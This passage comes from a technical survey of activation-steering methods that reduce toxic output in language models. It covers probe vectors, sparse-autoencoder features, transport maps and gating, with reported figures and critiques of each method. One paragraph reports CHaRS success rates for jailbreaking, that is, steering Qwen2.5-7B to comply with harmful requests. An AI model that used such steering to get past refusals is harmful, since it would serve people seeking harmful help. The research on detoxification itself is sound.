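where $z$ contains the original logits, $s'$ is the standard deviation after the subtraction, $\bar w$ is $w$ minus the average of its entries, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. (The formula leaves out the constant that the normalization adds.) The relative penalties of different words are still fixed, but their size now varies with $s'$ from token to token. The factor $s/s'$ also stretches or shrinks all the original logits, much like a change of temperature.

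If $\alpha w$ is short compared with $x$, then $s'$ is close to $s$ and the blocklist is a good approximation. Lee and colleagues subtract from the residual stream before the final normalization, so the blocklist is an approximation of their method. Geva and colleagues also leave normalization out of their derivation, but checked that their findings hold with it included.

Subtracting a vector several layers before the output changes the residual stream that the remaining attention and feed-forward components process. Their response depends on the context, so the effect isn't limited to a fixed list of penalties.

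### Separate vectors for different kinds of toxicity

In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) replaced the single probe with five because the Jigsaw comments contain some kinds of abuse far more often than others. Their training data included 8,449 obscene comments and 7,877 insults, but only 1,405 attacks on someone's identity and 478 threats. A single probe could achieve high accuracy while learning little about threats.

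DAPI has a vector for each of these four categories and one for "other", trained on 5,707 toxic comments with no specific label. To keep the vectors from all learning the same swearwords, the training loss includes a penalty on their similarity:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The penalty lowered the average cosine similarity between vectors from about 0.36 to 0.25. The similarity between the threat and insult vectors fell from 0.25 to 0.02, but the insult and obscenity vectors still had a similarity of 0.71. The top words of the threat vector changed from a mixture of "murdering" and junk strings to "kill", "stabbing" and "deaths". The top words of the identity vector include neutral names for groups, such as "lesbians".

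At each generation step, DAPI averages the activations of all tokens so far, taken just before the last layer's feed-forward part. It then picks whichever of the five vectors has the highest cosine similarity to this average. If all five similarities are negative, it subtracts nothing.

It then sets the steering strength using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

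$$D = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

DAPI calculates the next-token probabilities once without steering and once with a trial strength of 12.5. It keeps only the tokens that nucleus sampling would allow in at least one case, recalculates the probabilities and measures the divergence between the two distributions. It then converts the divergence into a strength within a chosen range, but the paper gives no formula for this. The strength averaged 16.8. DAPI needs no second forward pass because it changes only the vector that goes into the output matrix. In common GPT-2 software this vector is already normalized, which would make the blocklist equation exact for DAPI.

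Cho and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on the challenging prompts, always picking the most likely next token.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikitext-2 | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.415 | 18.77 | 0.828 |
| Activation Addition | 0.332 | 22.31 | 0.764 |
| Single probe vector | 0.224 | 20.11 | 0.845 |
| DExperts | 0.149 | 58.18 | 0.835 |
| DAPI | 0.089 | 18.78 | 0.804 |

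DAPI reduced toxicity by 79%, compared with 46% for the single probe. DAPI's reduction was about the same in GPT-2 XL (from 0.483 to 0.103). On 2,500 items from another dataset, FairPrism, DAPI reduced toxicity by only 37%, from 0.230 to 0.146, while the single probe reduced it to 0.183.

The nearly unchanged perplexity on Wikitext-2 suggests that DAPI mostly leaves harmless text alone, which is useful, but it doesn't measure the fluency of continuations where the method intervenes. Wikitext-2 consists of Wikipedia articles, on which DAPI probably subtracts a vector only rarely. When Cho and colleagues made it subtract the closest vector even if all similarities were negative, perplexity rose to 21.90. Human judgments provide some evidence about the fluency of detoxified text. Four raters compared continuations of 100 challenging prompts and found DAPI's about as natural as the unsteered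 model's.

The single probe might also be an unusually weak point of comparison. It classified 91% of validation comments correctly, but about 90% of the comments in the dataset are non-toxic. If the validation set had the same mix, a classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would have done almost as well.

Cho and colleagues grouped the prompts by their highest-scoring Perspective category to check whether the extra vectors helped with rare kinds of abuse. They used five vectors at a fixed strength for this test.

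| Category of prompt | No steering | Single probe | Five vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity attack | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

The single probe was weakest on identity attacks, where it reduced toxicity by 32%, compared with 48% on obscene prompts. With five vectors, the reductions were 70% for identity attacks and 72% for threats. But the reduction for insults also rose, from 47% to 71%, even though insults are common in the training data, so class imbalance can't be the only reason that five vectors work better than one.

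Cho and colleagues' ablation, which removed the components one after another, raises further doubts about the categories. Fixing the strength raised toxicity from 0.089 to 0.140, and also dropping the similarity penalty made no real difference. When they removed the "other" vector as well, toxicity rose to 0.274, which is worse than with the single probe. The four named categories were therefore not enough on their own, and much of the benefit depended on a vector for toxicity in general.

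DAPI's comparison of layers is hard to interpret because its table probably contains an error. Steering at layers 1, 12 and 24 gave toxicity scores of 0.356, 0.309 and 0.164, but all three rows list the same perplexity as the unsteered model and identical distinct-n values to four decimal places. Texts that differ this much in toxicity are very unlikely to have exactly the same diversity.

### Sparse autoencoders

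A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without using toxicity labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

$$h = r(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$x$ is an activation vector from the residual stream and $\hat x$ is its reconstruction. The function $r$ sets negative values, and in some versions small positive ones, to zero. Each entry of $h$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions. The SAE in the experiments below has about 25,000 features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token.

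Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept. If one feature responds to profanity and another to politics, a researcher can subtract the profanity direction and leave the politics direction alone, which isn't possible with a difference of means that mixes the two.

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used existing SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, at two layers in each model. To find toxic features, they fed the models a sequence of profane and derogatory words. They selected either the five features with the strongest activations or the ten that activated on the most tokens, then discarded irrelevant ones using the automatically written descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. This left three to eight features per layer.

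The simplest intervention sets a toxic feature to zero. Steering instead subtracts a much larger amount:

$$x' = x - \alpha_f\, d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha_f$ is the highest activation of that feature in the SAE's training data, multiplied by a steering strength between 0.5 and 2.5. If a feature has an activation of 3 on the current token and a maximum of 50, setting it to zero removes three copies of its direction. Steering at a strength of 1 removes 50. Goyal and colleagues tried using the mean activation instead of the maximum, but it was too close to zero to have much effect.

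They compared three levels of aggressiveness:

| Level | Tokens that it changes | Features that it subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | All tokens | One, chosen because it reduced toxicity the most |
| Per input | All tokens, if at least one activates a toxic feature | The most strongly activated toxic feature |
| Per token | Only tokens that activate a toxic feature | Every toxic feature that the token activates |

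The tests scored responses to the challenging prompts with the Detoxify classifier. Setting features to zero lowered the toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 Small and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, but DPO lowered it more in both models. Constant steering at layer 5 with a strength of 2 or more reduced GPT-2's toxicity almost to zero. In Gemma, constant steering at a strength of 2.5 reduced toxicity to 0.11 at both layers. At strengths of 1.5 and above, constant steering outperformed all five competing methods, including DPO, fine-tuning and a prompt asking for non-toxic text.

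The GPT-2 result is of little use because nearly all of the model's continuations under constant steering were incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Goyal and colleagues measured fluency by asking GPT-4o mini to rate 250 continuations per setting as 0, 1 or 2. Gemma's fluency stayed roughly the same. The difference may be due to Gemma's larger size or its different type of SAE, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

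Per-input and per-token steering kept more of GPT-2's text at least partly fluent than constant steering did. But per-token steering left toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than per-input steering. One likely reason is that the model predicts a toxic word while processing the token before it, which may be harmless and activate no toxic feature. In Gemma, both methods reduced toxicity almost as much as constant steering.

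The choice of feature made a large difference. With constant steering at Gemma's layer 10, toxicity was 0.11 when Goyal and colleagues selected features by frequency and 0.32 when they selected them by activation strength. They reported the best feature for each layer and apparently chose it using the test prompts, so a feature chosen in advance might do worse.

Larger SAEs did not improve detoxification, and a Gemma SAE with about 65,000 features left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than one with 16,000. In a larger SAE, a broad toxic feature can split into several narrow ones, and subtracting one leaves the others in place. Subtracting the sum of the larger SAE's toxic directions reduced the gap to 0.01.

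Scores on knowledge benchmarks fell only slightly. Across seven standard tests, the largest drop at the maximum strength was about 6% for GPT-2, on yes-or-no reading questions, and about 2% for Gemma. GPT-2's small drop is mostly due to the limits of the tests. At that strength the model could barely write a coherent sentence, but such benchmarks usually compare the probabilities of given answers and don't require any writing. GPT-2 also had little knowledge to lose because it is a small model.

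Steering the instruction-tuned version of Gemma with the base model's SAEs lowered its toxicity, initially 0.31, by up to 0.13 at layer 10 and up to 0.19 at layer 20. In the few answers Goyal and colleagues read, the model with per-token steering could still explain why slurs are harmful or where a swearword came from, though it sometimes censored the word itself.

The method finds its features using a list of offensive words, so it targets profanity and open insults. It may miss prejudice expressed in polite language.

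### Steering several layers at once

After a vector is subtracted at one layer, later layers can add toxicity back. Subtracting vectors at several layers can prevent this, but each subtraction alters the input to the next, and the combined effect may be too strong. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., August 2026) tries to avoid this by selecting SAE features that point in similar directions at different layers.

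CircuitSteer uses SAEs at four layers of Gemma-2-2B (6, 12, 18 and 24) and five layers of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. It links a feature at one of these layers to a feature at the next if both are active on the same text and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. This threshold is well above chance, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

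Each link then gets a score:

$$S = P(\text{link} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{link} \mid \text{benign})$$

A link that appears in 40% of toxic texts and 5% of benign ones scores 0.35. CircuitSteer keeps the 30 highest-scoring links, if they score above 0.05. At each layer, it averages the directions of all the features in these links and subtracts the average, using the same steering strength at every layer. It needs the SAEs only to build the vectors, which took about 38 seconds for Gemma. Steering with them adds no more overhead during generation than steering with other precomputed vectors.

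Saadatinia and colleagues measured how far the Detoxify score fell on 50 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. For each method, they report the steering strength that reduced the score most while keeping perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5 times its unsteered value.

| Method | Gemma: fall in toxicity | Perplexity ratio | Llama: fall in toxicity | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for polite text | 0.053 | 1.27 | 0.110 | 0.80 |
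| Difference of means, one layer | 0.022 | 1.02 | 0.090 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means, last three layers | 0.070 | 0.95 | 0.114 | 0.83 |
| Inference-time intervention | 0.119 | 1.12 | No valid setting | – |
| CircuitSteer | 0.113 | 1.32 | 0.128 | 0.51 |

CircuitSteer was the most effective method on Llama, by a small margin, and a close second on Gemma. The perplexity limits are very loose at the lower end. A ratio of 0.51 means the steered text was about twice as predictable as the original, which could reflect fewer incoherent passages or more repetition. In some Llama ablations the ratio was around 0.1, and the paper still counts these results as valid.

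The comparison with the difference of means also depends heavily on the choice of layers. When Saadatinia and colleagues moved the difference-of-means vectors to the four Gemma layers that CircuitSteer uses, the largest fall in toxicity was 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's 0.113. However, only two of the seven strengths they tried kept perplexity within the limits, and one of those was zero, whereas CircuitSteer stayed within them at all seven. CircuitSteer's main advantage on this task is that its strength is easier to set.

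There is little evidence that aligning the features matters for toxicity. At a fixed strength on Gemma, the full method lowered toxicity by 0.075. The reduction was 0.088 without the similarity requirement, 0.057 with only one layer, and 0.062 with random directions in place of the trained SAE. Scores varied widely between prompts, and with 50 prompts the standard error is about 0.03, so the test can't distinguish these versions. On Llama, steering one layer worked exactly as well as steering all five, although the random directions had no valid setting there. The paper's evidence for aligning features is stronger for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

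CircuitSteer's side effects were fairly small. On benign prompts, it raised Gemma's median perplexity from 27.5 to 30.4, while single-layer difference of means raised it to at least 41.8. At a strength of 3, accuracy on MMLU fell from 46% to 43% in Gemma and from 67.2% to 64.1% in Llama. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 23.6% to 22.0% in Gemma and from 82.4% to 80.0% in Llama.

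Saadatinia and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model than most in this literature. Toxicity fell by 0.212 at a strength of 1 and by 0.451 at a strength of 4, while perplexity stayed between 0.90 and 1.01 times its original value. Multi-layer difference of means produced similar reductions of 0.241 and 0.417, but the paper doesn't report perplexity for that method on this model.

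## Steering strength, loss of fluency and steering only some tokens

Every method described so far requires the user to choose a steering strength. Low values leave much of the toxicity, while high values damage the text. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov measured this trade-off for a single difference-of-means vector in Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The models continued 3,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with up to 50 tokens each, always picking the most likely next token. Makarov subtracted the same multiple of the vector from the residual stream at every token, at one layer halfway through the network. The table gives the mean score from toxic-bert, a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments.

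| Steering strength | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

Each unit of strength removed about half of the remaining toxicity in Gemma and between 35% and 42% of it in Granite. Each added unit therefore helped less. The first lowered Gemma's score by about 0.075, and the third by 0.022. At strength 3, 50 of Gemma's 3,000 continuations still scored 0.5 or more, down from about 465 without steering. Median perplexity was 33% higher than without steering in Gemma and 36% higher in Granite. Fixed subtraction reduces fluency nearly as much on harmless prompts.

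### Comparing methods at the same toxicity

Steering strengths aren't comparable between vectors. In Makarov's experiments, Gemma's toxicity at strength 3 was 0.025 when the vector was estimated from tokens throughout each comment and 0.008 when it was estimated from only the last token. The lower toxicity doesn't make the last-token vector better, because that vector steers harder at the same nominal strength, and text generated with it deteriorates steeply above strength 3.

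Comparing methods at the same toxicity avoids this problem. Suppose a single vector gives a toxicity of 0.04 and a perplexity of 10 at strength 2, and a toxicity of 0.01 and a perplexity of 14 at strength 3. A rival method reaches a toxicity of 0.02 with a perplexity of 11.5. It has a higher perplexity than the vector at strength 2 and a higher toxicity than the vector at strength 3. On a logarithmic scale, 0.02 is halfway between 0.04 and 0.01, so the vector would have a perplexity of about 12 at that toxicity, which makes the rival slightly more fluent.

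Makarov ran the single vector at strengths up to 6 to draw such a curve, and comparing the methods at equal toxicity sometimes reversed the result. On Granite, a more complex map described below had 17% higher perplexity than the single vector at strength 3, but it also left much less toxicity. The vector needed a strength of about 4.4 to match the map's toxicity, and the map's perplexity was then 12.5% lower than the vector's.

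Even this comparison fails when the text breaks down, because gibberish is rarely toxic. One of Makarov's badly tuned maps made Gemma's continuations collapse into repeated fragments at strength 3. Distinct-4 fell to 0.53, compared with about 0.9 for the single vector. But median perplexity improved from 7.0 at strength 2 to 6.5 at strength 3, because loops of short words are easy to predict. Without a check for repetition, the map would have seemed to become safer and more fluent.

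### Activation transport

Subtracting one vector can align the average toxic activation with the average non-toxic one, but it can't change how widely the activations spread or treat different kinds of toxic text differently. Several methods try to address these limits with optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible. If both sets of activations are bell-shaped with the same spread, the optimal map subtracts the difference of means, so fixed subtraction is a special case of optimal transport.

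Activation transport, or AcT, is a 2025 method with two versions. Mean-AcT subtracts a difference of means at every layer and computes these vectors in order:

$$d^{l} = \mu_{\text{tox}}^{l} - \mu_{\text{non}}^{l}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{tox}}^{l}$ is the average toxic activation at layer $l$ after steering at the earlier layers. If that steering has already removed most of the difference, $d^{l}$ is short and the method subtracts little more. If every vector were computed on the unmodified model, the method could subtract the same difference many times.

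Linear-AcT also rescales each coordinate $j$ of the activation:

$$x_j' = \omega_j x_j + \beta_j$$

Suppose the toxic values of one coordinate follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the non-toxic values follow one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Mean-AcT would move a toxic value of 6 down by 3, to 3. Linear-AcT would also halve the value's distance from the mean, from 2 to 1, so it would end up at 2.

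The rescaling seems to add little. According to Makarov, the original AcT paper reported 0.54% toxic continuations with Mean-AcT and 0.56% with Linear-AcT on Gemma-2-2B.

### Different vectors for different clusters

Both versions of AcT still treat toxic text as one group. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, argue that a concept can occupy several separate regions of activation space, each needing its own vector. Their method, CHaRS, sorts the toxic and the non-toxic activations into $k$ clusters each, then computes a transport plan that sets how much of each toxic cluster to send to each non-toxic cluster, favoring nearby pairs.

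Each toxic cluster thereby gets a displacement $D_i$, which runs from its center $\mu_i$ to the average of the non-toxic centers that the plan assigns to it. During generation, CHaRS adds a mixture of the displacements to every activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(x)\, D_i, \qquad w_i(x) \propto p_i\, e^{-\lVert x - \mu_i \rVert^2 / (\sigma h(x))}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of toxic activations in cluster $i$, and the weights $w_i(x)$ sum to 1. The scale $h(x)$ is the median squared distance from $x$ to the cluster centers. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how heavily the mixture weights the nearest clusters.

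Abdullaev and colleagues steered three models layer by layer, as in AcT, and scored their continuations of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | No steering | 2.93% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | CHaRS | 0.53% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | No steering | 4.80% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
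| Llama 3 8B | Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | CHaRS | 1.23% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No steering | 3.43% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CHaRS | 1.03% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

CHaRS left 21% less toxicity than Linear-AcT in Gemma, 36% less in Llama and 43% less in Qwen. The perplexity of the continuations hardly changed, but perplexity on Wikipedia rose by 5% to 7% with CHaRS and by about 2% with Linear-AcT, and MMLU accuracy was slightly lower in all three models. CHaRS may therefore have reduced toxicity more simply because it steered harder. For this task, the paper doesn't compare the two methods at equal toxicity, and it doesn't compare CHaRS with a plain difference of means.

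### Why the clusters often change nothing

Makarov proved that the average displacement doesn't depend on how the plan pairs the clusters. For example, two toxic clusters of equal size might have centers at (4, 0) and (0, 4), and two non-toxic ones might have centers at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Pairing | Displacement from (4, 0) | Displacement from (0, 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centers | (−3, 0) | (0, −3) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
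| Farthest centers | (−4, 1) | (1, −4) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

The average is always the non-toxic mean, (0.5, 0.5), minus the toxic mean, (2, 2). If the clusters differ in size, the same holds for an average weighted by size:

$$\sum_{i} p_i D_i = \mu_{\text{non}} - \mu_{\text{tox}}$$

This is because the plan has to use up every toxic cluster and fill every non-toxic one exactly once, so CHaRS can differ from a single vector only where the mixing weights $w_i(x)$ differ from the cluster sizes $p_i$.

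With the settings in the published CHaRS code, CHaRS adds nearly the same vector to every token. The code groups whole comments into four clusters and represents each comment by the average of its tokens. These averages lie close together and far from any single token, so a token is nearly the same distance from all four clusters. The typical token's mixing weights were within 3% of the cluster sizes, and the average push was within 3% of the ordinary difference of means. At strength 2, CHaRS and the single vector produced identical continuations for 54% of the prompts in Gemma and 46% in Granite.

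Those results come from steering one layer. Makarov also ran the authors' code at every layer and compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT using equivalence tests. An ordinary significance test may find no difference just because there is too little data, but an equivalence test passes only if the data rule out any difference larger than a margin set in advance, here 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. CHaRS and Mean-AcT were equivalent in all eight tests, which covered two models, two strengths and two measures. The largest differences were 3.1% in toxicity and 0.3% in perplexity.

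Gemma-2-2B is the only model in both studies. CHaRS had its smallest reported advantage on this model, and its spread overlapped with that of Linear-AcT. Makarov didn't test Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5-7B, where the gains were larger, and used greedy decoding, while the CHaRS study used sampling. Steering every layer also raised Gemma's perplexity on human-written text by about 25%, whereas published increases on Wikipedia text were 1.5% to 7.2%. The two setups may therefore differ in some way that nobody has identified. The equivalence also depends on averaging over whole comments. When Makarov fitted both methods to last tokens, CHaRS left 34% less toxicity than the single vector in Granite at strength 3.

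### A map that does beat one vector

The identity suggests how to build a clustered map that differs from a single vector. Makarov clustered about 30,000 individual tokens from each group of comments into 32 clusters and lowered the bandwidth from 1 to 0.1, so that each token's shift depends mostly on its nearest clusters. A second map uses the same clusters and plan but has a very wide bandwidth and ignores cluster sizes. It shifts all tokens almost identically, in a direction slightly different from the difference of means, so it serves as a control.

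| Model | Strength | One vector | Nearly constant map | Token-level map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 2 | 0.077 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 3 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.020 |

At strength 3, the token-level map left 39% less toxicity than the single vector in Gemma and 61% less in Granite. At matched toxicity, its perplexity was also 7.2% lower in Gemma and 12.5% lower in Granite. At strength 1, the two methods did not differ significantly. The advantage at strengths 2 and 3 held in 27 of 28 further comparisons, which varied the layer, the clustering's random seed and the model's numerical precision.

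The nearly constant map also left about 30% less toxicity than the single vector at strength 3, although it doesn't distinguish between tokens. Its push is 4% to 10% longer than the single vector's along the difference of means and points slightly to one side. In Gemma, the token-level map didn't leave significantly less toxicity than this control at either strength, so much of the gain there may come from a better single vector. The evidence for treating tokens differently is stronger in Granite, but the two maps differ in both bandwidth and cluster weighting, so that comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

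Most of the large clusters contain function words and other common words, and the clusters also don't correspond to kinds of toxicity such as insults and threats. The token-level map steers words typical of toxic comments about as strongly as the single vector does, but it steers function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less. In Granite, other classifiers also measured less toxicity with the map than with the single vector. In Gemma, a classifier for offensive tweets confirmed the map's advantage only at strength 3, where it measured 9% less toxicity, and a ToxiGen classifier showed no significant difference.

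The transport plan has to pair clusters sharply. When the token-level map used the more blurred plan from the CHaRS code, the generated text collapsed into fragments. A blurred plan moves every cluster toward nearly the same point, the overall non-toxic mean, so each displacement also removes whatever distinguishes its cluster from other toxic text. This may be why the sentences become fragmented. Makarov didn't test whether a simpler sharp pairing would work as well as optimal transport.

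Abdullaev and colleagues did compare pairings, but for jailbreaking, where the aim is to make a model comply with harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, optimal transport succeeded on 95.2% of the 104 test prompts at its best number of clusters, and pairing each cluster with its nearest neighbor succeeded on 94.2%, a difference of one prompt. At five clusters, however, nearest-neighbor pairing succeeded on only 76.9%, so optimal transport may be less sensitive to the number of clusters.

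### Steering compressed models

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights in fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Quantization slightly changes the activations, so a vector fitted to the original model might not suit the quantized one. Makarov tested an 8-bit format, INT8, and a 4-bit format, NF4.

Compressing the models to NF4 moved the difference of means by about 11% to 13% of its length, and compressing them to INT8 moved it by 2% to 3%. At strength 3, the token-level map still removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity in the compressed models and kept its advantage over the single vector. On NF4, maps fitted to the original model did about as well as maps refitted to the compressed model. The extra toxicity was at most 14% of what the single vector leaves. A user can therefore probably reuse an existing vector. NF4 raised the toxicity of unsteered Granite by 12%, so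 a model's toxicity is worth measuring again after compression.

### Feedback from layer to layer

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, keep a single vector per layer but compute it with a rule from control engineering. They treat the difference of means that remains at each layer as an error to correct. Mean-AcT corrects in proportion to the current error, like a heater whose power depends on how cold the room is now. If later layers keep adding toxicity back, such a controller settles with some error left over. PID steering adds two terms:

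$$u^{l} = K_p d^{l} + K_i \sum_{j \le l} d^{j} + K_d\,(d^{l} - d^{l-1})$$

The vector $u^{l}$ replaces $d^{l}$ in the subtraction, and the constants $K$ weight its three terms. The sum grows as long as an error persists, so it eventually removes the error but can overshoot. The last term responds to how quickly the error is changing and reduces the overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues observed all three effects in the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, although a smaller difference in the activations doesn't guarantee less toxic text.

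Simai and colleagues instead gave up the assumption that one direction is enough and developed nonlinear erasure and steering.

### Deciding when to steer

Makarov's token-level map still changes every token, harmless or not. On non-toxic prompts at strength 3 it raised perplexity by 25% in Gemma and 37% in Granite, slightly more than the single vector did. DAPI, described earlier, adjusts its strength from token to token at the last layer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, introduced DSAS, which does something similar for almost any steering method and at many layers. With fixed subtraction, it becomes

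$$x' = x - \alpha\, g(x)\, d, \qquad g(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function from the linear probe that converts any number into a probability. The gate $g(x)$ estimates how likely it is that an activation comes from toxic text. A token with a gate value of 0.9 gets 90% of the subtraction, and one with 0.05 gets 5%.

DSAS trains one gate per layer on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. So few examples can't determine thousands of weights, so DSAS first reduces the activations to five principal components. It trains the gate on each sentence's average activation, then applies it to each token separately. It uses averages because nobody has labeled which tokens make a sentence toxic. If the gate learns nothing useful, its values stay near 0.5 and all tokens get about half the usual subtraction.

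Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested DSAS on a dataset of prompts written to provoke toxic replies. For each method, they chose the steering strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowering the MMLU score by at most 3%. The table gives toxicity in percent, first without the gate and then with it.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
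|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.5 → 11.8 | 7.0 → 3.2 | 18.8 → 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |

LinEAS shifts and rescales each coordinate as Linear-AcT does, but trains the maps for all layers together. The gate lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons, by 18% to 65%. It helps because steering degrades harmless text less, so the steering can be stronger within the same limits.

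CAST, an older gate, turns steering on or off by comparing the activation's cosine similarity to a threshold. It did poorly on Gemma (14.1%) but reached 11.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, better than two of the three combinations that used DSAS's graded gate.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues illustrated the effect with vectors that steered away from sentences about bananas, instead of toxic language, and toward refusals. They gave the model the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With ordinary steering, the model abandoned the story and wrote about computer code. With DSAS at twice the strength, it continued the story. DSAS didn't make the steered text coherent, however. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, difference-of-means steering with DSAS produced "He lives in the file" and some computer jargon.

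The gate can also be trained together with the steering map. This requires a penalty for changing harmless activations, because otherwise training pushes nearly all gate values toward 1 and the method steers everything. On Gemma, the best jointly trained version of LinEAS lowered toxicity to 0.9%, but on Qwen2.5-7B joint training did no better than training the gate separately.

### Steering only some coordinates

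When DSAS steers a token, it still changes every coordinate of the activation. *GAPS* adds two tests for each coordinate. The first drops coordinates that carry little information about toxicity. It estimates the probability that a randomly chosen toxic activation has a higher value in a given coordinate than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, where 0.5 means the coordinate is uninformative. With 700 examples of each kind, this test keeps only coordinates with a probability below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

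The second test asks whether a coordinate currently looks toxic. GAPS fits one bell curve to its toxic values and another to its non-toxic values, and steers the coordinate only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve. If the two curves have means of 2 and 0 and equal spread, this means steering only values above 1. The full update is

$$x' = x - \alpha\, g(x)\, (m_{\text{sep}} \odot m_{\text{post}}(x)) \odot d$$

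where $g(x)$ is the gate from DSAS or CAST, and the two masks $m$ contain a 1 for each coordinate that passes the test and a 0 for each that fails.

The second test can give the wrong result if the curves have different spreads. Suppose the means are still 2 for toxic values and 0 for non-toxic values, but the standard deviations are 2 and 1. A value of −5 is then more likely under the wider toxic curve, even though it lies far on the non-toxic side. GAPS would subtract from it and push it further from both groups.

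In the GAPS experiments on Gemma-3 4B, the unsteered model produced toxic text in 6.52% of its continuations of toxic prompts. DSAS alone lowered this rate to 3.52%, and DSAS with GAPS lowered it to 0.48%, under the same limits on how much perplexity and knowledge could worsen. In 5,000 continuations, these rates amount to 326, 176 and 24 toxic texts. Adding GAPS to CAST also lowered the rate, from 3.70% to 2.14% in Gemma and from 3.56% to 2.12% in Qwen3 1.7B.

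The GAPS experiments may have put DSAS at a disadvantage because they steer only layer 15, whereas Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steer many layers and cut Gemma-2-2B's toxicity by 81% with the difference of means. The models and prompts also differ, so it is unclear how much GAPS would add to DSAS in its original form.

*GAPS* attributes most of the gain to the second test in its abstract, but the toxicity results for CAST are mixed. In Qwen, toxicity was 2.16% with the second test alone, almost as low as with both, and 3.20% with the first alone. In Gemma, the first test alone did slightly better (2.78%) than the second alone (3.06%).

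### A fixed share of steered tokens

A gate that steers more tokens will usually remove more toxicity, even if it selects them badly. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixed the share of tokens each method could steer, so that the methods differed only in which tokens they steered. All methods subtracted the same vector, built from ten sparse-autoencoder features, at the same strength.

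Their simpler gate, CFP, measures how far each activation extends in the non-toxic direction and steers the tokens that score lowest. CLABS also takes recent tokens into account. It standardizes the same measurement to get an alignment score $s_t$ for token $t$, compares it with a target of 0.75, and keeps a running average of the shortfall:

$$e_t = 0.75 - s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = 0.8\,\bar e_{t-1} + 0.2\,e_t$$

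It then steers the token with probability

$$p_t = p_0 + e_t + 0.2\,\bar e_t$$

after limiting the result to between 0 and 1. The constant $p_0$ sets the overall share of steered tokens. With $p_0$ = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.3 on a single token gives a probability of 41%. If the shortfall has lasted for many tokens, the probability rises to 46%. At these settings, the memory makes only a small difference.

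An ablation on Gemma-2-2B that steered half the tokens gives similar evidence. The table shows how far the toxicity score fell in continuations of up to 64 tokens.

| Rule for choosing tokens | Fall in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
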